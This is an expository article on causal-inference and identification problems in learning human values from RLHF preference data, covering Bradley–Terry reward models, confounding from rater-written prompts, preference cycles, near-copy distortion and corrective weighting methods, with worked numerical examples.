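# Identification problems in learning human values from observational preference data

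## Preference data, reward models and what it means to identify something

Preference data are records of a prompt, two or more candidate responses to it, and the response that a person chose. Companies that build language models collect many such records and train their models to produce the kind of response people chose, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Companies still use the method for large commercial models. For example, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the model's training text.

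Developers often describe the aim of this training as alignment with human values. How far the preference records are evidence of what people value is largely a question for causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what would have happened under conditions that did not occur. A rater, meaning anyone whose choice enters the data, saw particular responses to a particular prompt, for reasons that may be related to the rater. A developer wants to know what people would choose among other responses to other prompts, and often what people other than the raters would choose. Inferring this from the recorded choices requires assumptions, and no amount of data can check all of them.

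### From a choice to a trained model

RLHF usually begins with a language model that developers have trained to imitate good answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual next steps. The model writes two responses, y and y′, to a prompt x, and a rater picks one. The developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score r(x, y). They then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

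The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of choosing one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y chosen over y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

A gap of 0 gives each response an even chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, since 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.731, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. To fit a reward model, we infer the scores from the choices, adjusting the scores until the formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 raters chose y over y′, and nothing else constrained the two scores, the fitted gap would be about 1. Real data sets seldom have 100 judgements of one pair, so the network has to rely on judgements of pairs that look similar.

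The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 3 and 2 fit the choices exactly as well as scores of 103 and 102. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that adding any function of the prompt alone to the scores leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A comparison therefore cannot show whether either response was good. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often just the better of two and that both may be wrong.

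In the last stage, the training algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty equal to β times a measure of how far the language model has drifted from its starting point. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model. It replaces the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula with the language model's log-probabilities, measured relative to the starting model's, and fits them to the choices. Because it uses the same choices and the same formula, it raises the same questions about what can be established from those choices.

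In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested how well the formula describes real choices by comparing their reward models' score gaps with choices the models had not trained on. The two matched very closely for models trained only on judgements of helpfulness, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements were slightly underconfident. They also found significant failures once reinforcement learning pushed scores far above the usual range. This is a problem because the last stage is meant to raise scores, and a reward model is useful for scoring responses that no rater has compared.

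### Choices that nobody recorded

Potential outcomes are the standard tool in causal inference for reasoning about such cases. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, introduce them with a patient who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. The patient has two potential outcomes, one with the transplant and one without, but we can observe only one of them. The transplant caused the death if the patient would have lived without it.

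In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) apply the potential-outcomes framework to preference data. The prompt and the two responses are the treatment, and the rater's choice is the outcome. Let L(x; y, y′) be 1 if a rater would choose y over y′ under prompt x, and 0 if the rater would choose y′. Each rater has a table of these potential choices, with one entry for every pair of responses that could be shown under each prompt. With a thousand prompts and ten candidate responses each, the table has 45,000 entries, and a rater who judges 200 pairs leaves the other 44,800 unobserved.

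A developer wants to know E[L(x; y, y′)], the share of all raters who would choose y if all of them judged the pair, but the data contain E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′], the share who chose y among those who did judge it. Capital letters stand for what a rater saw. The two shares are equal under three assumptions.

Consistency says that the recorded choice is the rater's potential choice for the pair on the screen:

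L = L(X; Y, Y′).

This assumption fails when the description of the pair omits something that changes the choice. Hernán and Robins give the example of a surgical trial whose protocol did not specify how experienced the surgeons had to be, so "the operation" covered several different operations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention that raters may systematically favour whichever response appears on the left. If they do, L(x; y, y′) has no single value until someone specifies the layout. The instructions matter too, because a rater looking at the same pair can choose differently when told to "pick the more helpful" than when told to "pick the more truthful".

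Unconfoundedness says that what raters would choose is statistically independent of what they saw:

L(x; y, y′) ⊥ (X, Y, Y′), for every x, y and y′.

This assumption fails when there is a confounder, meaning anything that influences both what a rater sees and how the rater judges it. For example, a rater's profession may affect both which prompts they see and which answers they prefer. If a researcher assigns pairs to raters at random, the assumption holds by design.

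Overlap, also called positivity, says that every pair has some chance of appearing:

0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′) < 1.

The overlap requirement is hard to meet for raw text. The number of possible responses is enormous, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that most recorded pairs have at most one rater. Any usable reward model therefore treats responses that share certain features as interchangeable, so the overlap requirement applies to the features instead.

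Under these three assumptions Kobalczyk and van der Schaar obtain the result that licenses a causal reading of preference data:

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

Among raters who saw the pair, consistency lets us replace the recorded choice with the potential choice. Unconfoundedness makes those raters' average potential choice equal to everyone's, and overlap guarantees that such raters exist. The Bradley–Terry model then converts the choice rate p into a score gap of ln(p / (1 − p)), so 73% again becomes a gap of 1, though the level of the scores stays unknown. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also point out that their assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and that data from several environments may allow weaker ones.

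### Why a larger sample may not help

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to learn. The study can fail to learn it because a small sample happens to be unrepresentative, or because even complete knowledge of the data would leave several values possible. Data and assumptions together identify an estimand when only one value fits them. The economist Tjalling Koopmans brought the term "identification" into econometrics in 1949, and proposed separating the two problems by imagining that the whole probability distribution behind the observations was already known. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, points out that sampling error shrinks as observations accumulate, whereas only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can fix a failure of identification.

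An invented example shows the difference. A prompt asks for a short Python function, and the two responses are bare code and the same code with a page of explanation. Programmers make up 20% of an annotation firm's raters, and 90% of them would choose the bare code, compared with 30% of the other raters. If everyone judged the pair, the bare code would get 42% of the choices (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3). But the firm sends coding work mostly to programmers, who supply 75% of the judgements on this pair, so the bare code gets 75% of the recorded choices (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3). In Bradley–Terry scores, the bare code leads by 1.1, whereas it would trail by 0.3 if every rater had judged the pair.

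Increasing the number of judgements from 100 to 10,000 narrows the 95% confidence interval from about 8.5 points either side of the recorded rate to less than one point, but it doesn't correct the error in the recorded rate.

The usual checks on a reward model would not catch the error either. A model fitted to these records would predict new judgements from the same firm very well, because the firm would keep routing its work in the same way. This matters for calibration results like those of Bai and colleagues, who limit their claim to future users whom the crowdworkers represent well.

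Now suppose the firm records each rater's occupation, C. Unconfoundedness can then take a weaker form, L(x; y, y′) ⊥ (X, Y, Y′) | C, which requires only that programmers who saw the pair resemble programmers who did not, and likewise for everyone else. The analyst weights the two groups' rates, 90% and 30%, by their shares of the pool and recovers 42%. Hernán and Robins call this standardisation. The overlap condition must be stronger, however, because each group now needs some chance of seeing the pair.

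If the firm had sent the pair only to programmers, the other raters' rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the rate for the whole pool anything from 18% to 98%. Econometricians call this partial identification, because the data narrow the pool's rate to a range without determining it. If instead one judgement in a thousand came from a non-programmer, the rate would be identified, and a large enough sample would give an accurate estimate, though one of ordinary size might be far off. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also distinguish scarce overlap, which makes estimation statistically difficult, from absent overlap, which prevents identification.

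An analyst can sometimes check overlap by counting which raters judged which pairs, but cannot verify unconfoundedness from the data. That would require comparing the potential choices of raters who saw a pair with those of raters who did not, and the second set is missing by definition. Hernán and Robins conclude that measuring more variables, however many, cannot make the assumption testable. An analyst who makes it therefore relies on knowledge of how the data came about.

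### Paid annotation can still be observational

Preference data are observational if the researcher did not randomly assign who judged what, whether or not the judges were paid. A company can run a randomised experiment on unpaid users, and a data set from a professional annotation firm can be observational.

One reason is that in many collection schemes the rater writes the prompt, reads two responses and picks one, so raters in effect choose what they judge. Lambert reports that it is still an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the responses, partly because of a worry that the model will flatter its questioner. If someone else labels them, a conversation of several turns cannot easily continue, because its author has to wait for that person to choose.

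The responses come from models, and developers prefer to use the model they are currently training or a closely related one. Text that such a model rarely writes will therefore rarely be compared. Given the conversation so far, the sampling of responses is independent of who will read them, so the choice of pair is close to random within a prompt. But this sampling doesn't randomize which rater gets which prompt, and in a long conversation the prompt includes everything the rater wrote and chose earlier.

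Staff then remove some records. According to Lambert, buyers of annotation expect to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open data set from Nvidia, documents its filters. Three to five annotators judged each sample, and staff kept the three judgements that agreed most with one another. They dropped samples where even those three differed widely, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had overlooked something. They also dropped every sample that any annotator had marked as having no valid response. These rules are sensible for producing a clean training signal, but they can make the published data show more agreement than the annotators had. If four annotators favour one response and a fifth strongly favours the other, the fifth judgement can be missing from the release. Nvidia's rules are at least public,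 whereas Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them.

### How Anthropic collected HH-RLHF

The HH-RLHF data set (for "helpful and harmless"), which Bai and colleagues gathered at Anthropic, is among the best documented, and it is observational in most of these ways. The raters were crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork. They wrote messages to a language model and chose between two responses at each turn, and the conversation continued from the chosen response. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

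For the helpfulness subset, workers asked for advice, information or help with a piece of text, and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness subset, they did red-teaming, which meant trying to provoke the model into harmful behaviour, such as assisting with a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* response. A developer who wants harmless behaviour has to reverse those labels. The researchers warned workers that red-teaming might be upsetting and frequently invited them to switch to the helpfulness task, so the workers who judged harmful material were partly self-selected.

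Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. At an early stage, about 20 workers had produced some 80% of the data. The researchers chose which workers to keep mainly by how well and how variedly they wrote, and didn't check whether their labels agreed with anyone else's. When the researchers later labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The interface also asked workers how strong each preference was. The researchers excluded comparisons with the weakest rating and weighted the rest equally.

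Data collection ran in three rounds. The first used a basic model and produced 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. The second showed workers responses that an early reward model had picked out as good, and produced 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 red-teaming comparisons. The third used models recently trained with RLHF and added 22,000 comparisons, all for helpfulness. Nearly every judgement of the later, better models therefore comes from the helpfulness task.

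Workers also judged replies to requests for help only by helpfulness, and replies to provocations only by harmfulness. The original data therefore do not record which reply to a provocation was more helpful. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar later designed an experiment on confounding around this gap.

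## Choosing the quantity to estimate

A developer who fits a reward model to a dataset like HH-RLHF could be trying to estimate any of four quantities, each of which requires assumptions that the less ambitious ones do not.

The least ambitious quantity is the label a rater would give to a new comparison from the same source. Predicting it requires only that future comparisons arise in the same way as past ones, and the developer can test the predictions on comparisons held back from training. In the example of the annotation firm, the right prediction for the bare code is 75%. Predictions get worse when the source changes. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four data sets and tested them on one of the four, UltraFeedback, which covers general-purpose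 instructions. The model trained on UltraFeedback ordered 82% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 74% for the model trained on HH-RLHF. A separate reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures measure agreement with a model's judgements, not people's.

A developer who intends to change what people see needs to know what raters would choose if pairs were assigned to them at random. Under random assignment, they would choose the bare code 42% of the time. Estimating that rate from observational records requires consistency, unconfoundedness and overlap.

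Even a perfectly randomised study of this kind gives only the share of people who would choose each response, not how preferences vary from person to person. If two responses each get half the choices, every rater may be indifferent and pick at random, or half may firmly want one response and half the other. Both populations produce the same anonymous records. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) concludes that no estimator can separate such cases if the records are anonymous and offer only two options. Linking several judgements to each rater would help, and so can measuring something besides choices. For example, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) combines choices with the time each rater took to identify the population's average preference, which choices alone do not determine. The result assumes that raters accumulate evidence until it reaches a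 threshold that is the same for everyone.

The most ambitious target is what people would value if they were informed and free of error. Estimating it requires a further assumption about how choices relate to values. Some choices may not relate to values at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), for example, describes annotators who have no preference and answer only because the task requires it.

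### The level and scale of the scores

Choice rates fix only the score differences within a prompt, even if the Bradley–Terry model is true and every rater judges every pair, which removes confounding and sampling error. Scores of (2, 1) and (102, 101) for the same two responses therefore imply the same choice rates. A response that scores 102 under one prompt may be worse than a response that scores 2 under another, so a developer cannot use the scores to find the questions a model answers badly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that the theory does not confine comparisons to a single prompt. Asking raters to compare answers to different questions would put the prompts' scores on a common scale, if raters can make sense of such comparisons.

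The missing level does no harm in the last stage of training. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the formula for the language model that best trades off score against drift from the starting model:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y | x) is the starting model's probability of writing y, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding 100 to every score under a prompt multiplies the exponential and Z(x) by the same factor, so the factor cancels.

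The size of the gap between two responses' scores depends on an assumption about noise. In Sun and colleagues' account, a rater perceives each response's score plus a personal error and picks the response with the larger total. If the difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution, the choice rates follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and a 73% rate means a gap of 1. If the difference follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, the gap is about 0.62. A change of units can't reconcile the two, because going from 73% to 99.9% multiplies the gap by 6.9 under logistic noise and by 5.0 under normal noise. Any claim that people prefer one thing "seven times as strongly" as another would partly reflect the analyst's choice of noise distribution.

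The Bradley–Terry model also assumes a fixed amount of noise, and any error in that assumption changes the scale of the scores. A score gap of 1 may reflect a mild preference among careful raters or a strong one among careless raters. In the training formula, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a developer who tunes β by looking at the results doesn't need to know the true scale. But one β cannot correct a scale that varies between prompts. If raters judge recipes carefully and legal advice carelessly, the same strength of preference will change the model's recipes more than its legal advice.

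### What the fit recovers when Bradley–Terry is false

So far the responses have had true scores. Pukdee and colleagues drop that assumption and begin with the records. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a record shows prompt x with y chosen over y′. The conditional preference distribution is

ω(y ≻ y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)),

which is simply the share of comparisons between y and y′ that y won. Every set of comparisons has such a distribution, whatever went on in the raters' heads. For a pair that nobody compared, it is undefined.

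Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce this distribution only if the odds for each pair equal a ratio h(x, y) / h(x, y′), with one positive number h for each response. The odds that A beats C must therefore equal the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C. Pukdee and colleagues show that this condition holds if the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two separate sources, such as a good generator and a bad one. They warn that the model may be wrong for data in which someone made the chosen response by editing the rejected one.

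If the odds do not multiply, fitting the model still returns scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the quantity the fit minimises is, apart from constants,

Σ (how often the pair appears) × KL(true choice rate ‖ fitted choice rate),

where the sum runs over pairs and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between two probabilities. The fit is thus a projection: it finds the Bradley–Terry model nearest to the true choice rates, and a pair counts towards "nearest" in proportion to how often raters compared it. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted choice rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when Bradley–Terry was true and by 6.6 points when it was false. The scores themselves were converging on the same target in both cases. More data had brought the second error down from 10.2 points, but no amount could bring it to zero.

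### A cycle of preferences

An invented example shows how much the choice of pairs can matter. Among three responses to one prompt, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time.

If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the fit gives all three responses the same score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that the best Bradley–Terry fit matches each response's average win rate when both responses in a pair come independently from the same distribution. Here every response wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, an average of 50%. The equal scores would suggest that people don't care which response they get, although people have a clear preference within every pair.

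Suppose raters never compare A with C. A 70% rate means a gap of ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.847, so A leads B and B leads C by 0.847 each, and A leads C by 1.69. The model predicts that A beats C about 84% of the time, but the true rate is 30%. (Normal noise would give 85%, so the logistic curve does not cause the error.) The model fits both observed pairs perfectly, and a test on held-out comparisons from the same source would not reveal the error.

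With the same people and the same preferences, any of the three responses can rank first, depending on which pair is left out. Without A–B comparisons the order is B, C, A, and without B–C comparisons it is C, A, B.

Including a few comparisons of the missing pair satisfies the overlap condition but does not correct the scores. If A–C makes up a tenth of the comparisons, the fitted model still gives A a 71% chance of beating C, while counting the choices on that pair would give the right answer, 30%. The error arises because no set of Bradley–Terry scores can match all three rates. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that whenever Bradley–Terry fails to capture the preferences, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses people were shown.

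Cycles can arise among people who are each perfectly consistent. Munos and colleagues give the example of three people who rank the responses C-A-B, B-C-A and A-B-C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Consistent rankings cannot produce a cycle in which all three majorities exceed two-thirds, so a 70% cycle also requires some people whose own choices are cyclic. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) cites studies going back to 1969 that document such choices. Its own method splits the comparisons into a part that a ranking can explain and a cyclic remainder. This would reveal the cycle here only if the data covered all three pairs, because with one pair missing the comparisons form a chain.

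It is less clear how common cycles are in preference data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a proof that a cycle becomes almost certain as the pool of annotators grows. But the proof relies on a probability model of people's preferences and does not measure how often real choices between chatbot answers form cycles.

### Near-copies and average win rates

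How often raters compare each pair matters even when majority preferences do not form a cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A majority prefers A to each alternative. But if raters compare all pairs equally often, A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 65%, the mean of 40% and 90%, so Bradley–Terry gives B the highest score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that Bradley–Terry ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule equivalent to ranking by average win rate, whenever raters differ in ways the data do not record. Balanced sampling therefore does not guarantee a ranking that agrees with majorities, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves the same for reward models that are linear in a response's features.

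Adding two near-copies of A, which tie with A and do as well as A against B and C, lowers A's average win rate to 55%. It lowers B's to 52.5%, because B now faces more responses that usually beat it. A therefore takes first place, although the new responses add no information about anyone's preferences.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that adding near-copies of responses can distort the standard fit, and they demonstrate the problem with descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions centred on romance scored highest in the original data, but those centred on art did after the researchers added near-copies. Their remedy, which gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others, kept the scores almost unchanged. It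 requires the analyst to decide what counts as resemblance and what the full range of possible responses is, neither of which can be determined from the comparisons. The researchers say that their demonstration does not show how common near-copies are in practice.

### When a misspecified score is good enough

How much distortion a developer can tolerate depends on what the score is for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that, when inferring rewards from behaviour, someone who only wants the best policy needs a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, and nothing more. Sun and colleagues apply a similar standard to language models. If a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, any score that puts responses in the right order is good enough, even if the choice rates it predicts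 are wrong.

That standard assumes there is a right order. The 70% cycle has no right order, and in the example without a cycle, the right order depends on the developer's aim. B is the right winner if the developer wants the best average record against a particular set of alternatives, and A is the right winner if the developer wants the response that majorities prefer to every other. Both aims lead to the same winner when the Bradley–Terry model is true. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that in this case RLHF's best response is the one that majorities prefer to every other, and that RLHF can miss that response when the model is false.

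For training with a drift penalty, the sizes of the gaps between scores must be right as well as their order, because the formula for the trained model uses those sizes. With β = 1, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by 2.7, and a gap of 0.62 multiplies them by 1.9.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far RLHF can fall short of the best possible average utility when users differ. In their model, each user has a private utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses by a personal Bradley–Terry formula, while the developer fits one set of scores to everybody. The shortfall is limited if the responses in each pair are drawn independently and training has no drift penalty. For example, if users would pick a response of utility 1 over one of utility 0 in 99.3% of cases, the response that RLHF selects has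 at least about a sixth of the best possible average utility. With a drift penalty, the best possible average utility can exceed the achieved one by a factor that grows exponentially as users more consistently choose the response with higher utility. That factor has no limit if the draws within a pair are correlated.

Their example of the exponential case has three responses. Most people love c, mildly like a and don't like b, while a tiny minority likes only b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c. Because of the minority, b does slightly better against c than a does, so the fit scores b above a, even though this makes it less accurate on the a–b pair, which raters seldom see. This error would be harmless if the trained model could write c, but the starting model almost never does and the penalty keeps c rare, so training can only shift probability from a to b.

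These are worst cases, and this one arises only when the compared responses come from a very different distribution than the starting model's responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two distributions match. Developers who collect comparisons of their current model's responses are closer to having matching distributions.

Another option is to stop giving each response a single score. Munos and colleagues train a network that takes two responses and predicts how often people choose one over the other. They then look for a language model whose responses would be preferred at least half the time against any other model's. For the 70% cycle, that model would write A, B and C equally often. The network can represent a cycle, and its estimates depend much less on how often each pair appears than single scores do. But for a pair that nobody has compared, such as A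 and C, it can only extrapolate from other pairs.

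## When raters write their own prompts

In HH-RLHF and many other data sets, the person who judges two responses also wrote the prompt. People with different interests and skills ask different questions, and they may also like different answers. If both are true, these interests and skills are confounders because they affect the prompt as well as the preference.

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are experts in some field. Whatever the prompt, experts prefer a detailed answer to a short one 90% of the time, and everyone else prefers the detailed answer 30% of the time. If all users judged all prompts, the detailed answer would win 60% of the comparisons (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3). But users judge only the answers to their own questions, and experts write 80% of the niche prompts and 20% of the common ones.

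| | Niche prompts | Common prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Share written by experts | 80% | 20% |
| How often detail wins in the records | 78% | 42% |
| Bradley–Terry gap from the records | 1.27 | −0.32 |
| How often detail would win if everyone judged | 60% | 60% |
| Bradley–Terry gap if everyone judged | 0.41 | 0.41 |

A reward model fitted to these records would score detailed answers higher on niche prompts and lower on common ones, even though no rater's taste for detail depends on the prompt.

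The 78% figure correctly describes the people who currently write niche prompts, but it will be wrong if the mix of users changes. If the chatbot became popular with patients and non-experts wrote half of the niche medical prompts, users would prefer the detailed response 60% of the time, while the reward model would still predict 78%.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use a similar case, in which medical experts ask about niche topics and like the jargon-filled answers they receive. They stress that unconfoundedness concerns who scores the texts, not what the texts contain. If people were assigned prompts at random, experts and non-experts would still disagree about jargon, but their disagreement would no longer distort the average.

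### How closely prompts track the people who write them

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested whether traits such as age, gender and religion predicted which topics people raised with language models. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who filled in a survey about themselves, wrote prompts on topics of their choosing and rated answers from 21 models. The researchers then sorted the opening prompts by topic. About 11% of the estimated relationships between traits and topics were significant at the 1% level, whereas chance alone would produce about 1%. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel, and women and non-binary people asked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did.

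Kirk and colleagues also found that participants who wrote near-identical prompts still disagreed about the answers. One group of these prompts, written by seven religious and seven irreligious participants, asked whether God exists. PRISM therefore meets both conditions for confounding.

However, the link between people and prompts was far from complete. In the study, 84% of small neighbourhoods of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would have made them, which favours overlap. Two of the study's three conversation types asked participants for something controversial or related to their values, so the link may be stronger or weaker in everyday use.

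Self-chosen topics also complicate comparisons between language models. Kirk and colleagues imagine that men ask about aliens more often than other raters do, and that one model answers those questions poorly. Men would then appear to dislike that model, even though any other group asking about aliens might have rated it just as low. In the real data, zephyr-7b ranked high in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, and claude-2 showed the opposite pattern.

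### Recorded, unrecorded and guessed expertise

If the chatbot's records show which users are experts, the analyst can standardise, as in the earlier example of the annotation firm. On niche prompts, experts prefer the more detailed response in 90% of comparisons, and everyone else prefers it in 30%. The two groups are equally large, so the analyst weights their rates equally and gets 60%. The same calculation also gives 60% on common prompts.

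Without a record of expertise, the analyst sees only that users prefer detail 78% of the time on niche prompts and 42% of the time on common ones. Those rates could equally come from a population with no experts, in which every user has the same two rates. In that case 78% would be the correct rate for all users on niche prompts, and no number of records would let the analyst distinguish this population from one with experts. Suppose each user writes one prompt and half of the prompts are niche. Users who wrote common prompts have never judged a niche answer, so their rate on niche prompts could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the rate for all users could be anything from 39% to 89%.

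A rater's expertise may be hard to infer from the conversation itself. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, tested how well a strong language model, Kimi K2.6, could infer seven traits of PRISM participants from a single conversation. It did better than always naming the most common group for only two traits, gender and English proficiency. For education, probably the nearest of the seven to expertise, it scored 33, the same as random guessing, while always naming the most common level scored 60. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the internal states of two smaller models. Most did better than guessing, but their accuracy was low.

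Even a much better guess about expertise would leave most of the error. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of experts and 80% of non-experts correctly. Among the niche prompts, detail wins 86% of the comparisons by supposed experts and 60% of those by supposed non-experts, half of whom are actually experts. Standardising on the guessed labels gives 73%, which removes only about a quarter of the 18-point error. An analyst could correct for the classifier's error rates, but estimating them would require a sample of users whose expertise someone had checked.

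### Cats, dogs and fish

Economists and computer scientists who study choices between products or travel routes have the same problem. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, examine what happens when the options people see depend on who they are. In their example, people are choosing pets, and a quarter of them are cat people while the rest are dog people. Cat people choose a dog 1/4 of the time, and dog people 3/4 of the time. Nobody wants a fish, so adding one to the options doesn't change anyone's choice.

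Cat people see {cat, dog} three times in four and {cat, dog, fish} one time in four. For dog people the proportions are reversed. Among those who see only a cat and a dog, half are therefore cat people, while nine in ten of those who also see a fish are dog people. The recorded rates are

P(dog | cat, dog) = 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 1/2

P(dog | cat, dog, fish) = 1/10 × 1/4 + 9/10 × 3/4 = 7/10.

If everyone saw both sets, the rate would be 1/4 × 1/4 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 5/8 in each. An analyst who trusted the records would conclude that offering a fish makes a dog more appealing. Psychologists have documented real context effects, in which an extra option changes how people see the others. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that a statistical model allowing for context effects would fit this false one, and would better predict new records from the same source as a result.

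Recorded rates can differ from the population's rates only if people differ both in how likely they are to see each set and in their tastes. Both are true of the chatbot's users, because experts ask different questions from other users and have different tastes.

When both conditions fail, the records can be arbitrarily misleading. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that a population of consistent choosers can produce any pattern of choice rates if the options shown depend on the chooser. To prove this, they take any table of choice rates and, for each set of options, invent a type of person whose fixed scores reproduce the rates for that set. If each type sees only its own set, the records match the table exactly, even though every person follows an ordinary choice model with stable scores.

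If different people judge different pairs, the 70% cycle among responses A, B and C in the previous section can arise even if no one's own choices are cyclic. One group could favour A over B by 0.847, a second B over C by the same amount, and a third C over A. If each group saw only its own pair, the records would show the full cycle.

Tomlinson and colleagues argue that something similar happened in two well-known surveys of San Francisco travel that researchers had often used to demonstrate context effects. In the survey of commuters, 72% of 1,661 people drove alone when their options were driving alone, public transport and two kinds of shared ride. When the options also included a bicycle, 83% of 829 people drove alone. If both groups had the same mix of consistent preferences, adding the bicycle could not have raised the share who drove alone, because an extra option can only take choices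 away from the others.

But the commuters did not all face the same options. The survey's analysts had inferred each person's options from their answers, including driving, for example, only for people with a licence and a car in the household. Each list of options therefore contained information about the person's circumstances. When Tomlinson and colleagues ignored personal characteristics, allowing for context effects greatly improved the fit in both surveys (p < 10⁻¹⁰). Once they included those characteristics, the improvement was no longer significant (p = 0.08 for commuting and 0.36 for shopping trips). Small context effects could remain, but most of the apparent effect disappeared when the model took account of who was choosing.

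### Weighting the records or modelling the rater

Tomlinson and colleagues adapt two standard corrections to choice data. One of these, inverse probability weighting, weights each record by one divided by the propensity, the probability that this person would see these options. Unlikely records count for more, so the weighted data resemble what random assignment would have produced.

In the chatbot example, suppose niche and common prompts are equally numerous, so that an expert's prompt is niche with probability 0.8 and a non-expert's with probability 0.2. On niche prompts, each expert judgement gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each non-expert judgement a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. Of 1,000 niche comparisons, experts made 800 and chose detail in 720, while non-experts made 200 and chose detail in 60. The weighted total for detail is 720 × 1.25 + 60 × 5 = 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60%.

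Regression controls leave the records as they are and add the rater's traits to the formula for the scores. The fitted gap in favour of detail is then 2.20 for experts and −0.85 for everyone else. Converting each gap back into a choice rate and averaging over the population gives 60% again. (Averaging the gaps first would give 66%, because the logistic curve isn't a straight line.)

The two methods agree here because expertise explains both the prompts and the tastes. In general they rely on different assumptions. Write a for a person, z for the person's recorded traits, S for the options shown and i for the option chosen. Weighting assumes

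P(S | a, z) = P(S | z),

meaning that once we know the recorded traits, nothing else about the person affects which options appear. It also requires overlap and a correct model of the propensities. In return it gives the population's average choice rates. Regression assumes

P(i | a, z, S) = P(i | z, S),

meaning that the recorded traits capture everything about the person that affects the choice. It also needs the right formula for the scores, and its reward is an accurate choice rate for each individual as well as the average.

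Weighting by department would work if a company handed out prompts by department, even if colleagues in the same department had very different tastes. Regression would work if users instead declared how much detail they like and that setting fully captured their taste, even if nobody could explain why they chose their prompts. An analyst can also combine the two methods in a doubly robust estimate, which is right if either set of assumptions holds. Tomlinson and colleagues warn that the combination makes the estimates more variable.

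Weighting can itself make the data less informative. With weights of 1.25 and 5, the 1,000 niche comparisons are about as informative as 640 unweighted ones. If experts wrote 99% of the niche prompts, non-experts' judgements would need a weight of 100, and the 1,000 comparisons would be about as informative as 40 unweighted ones.

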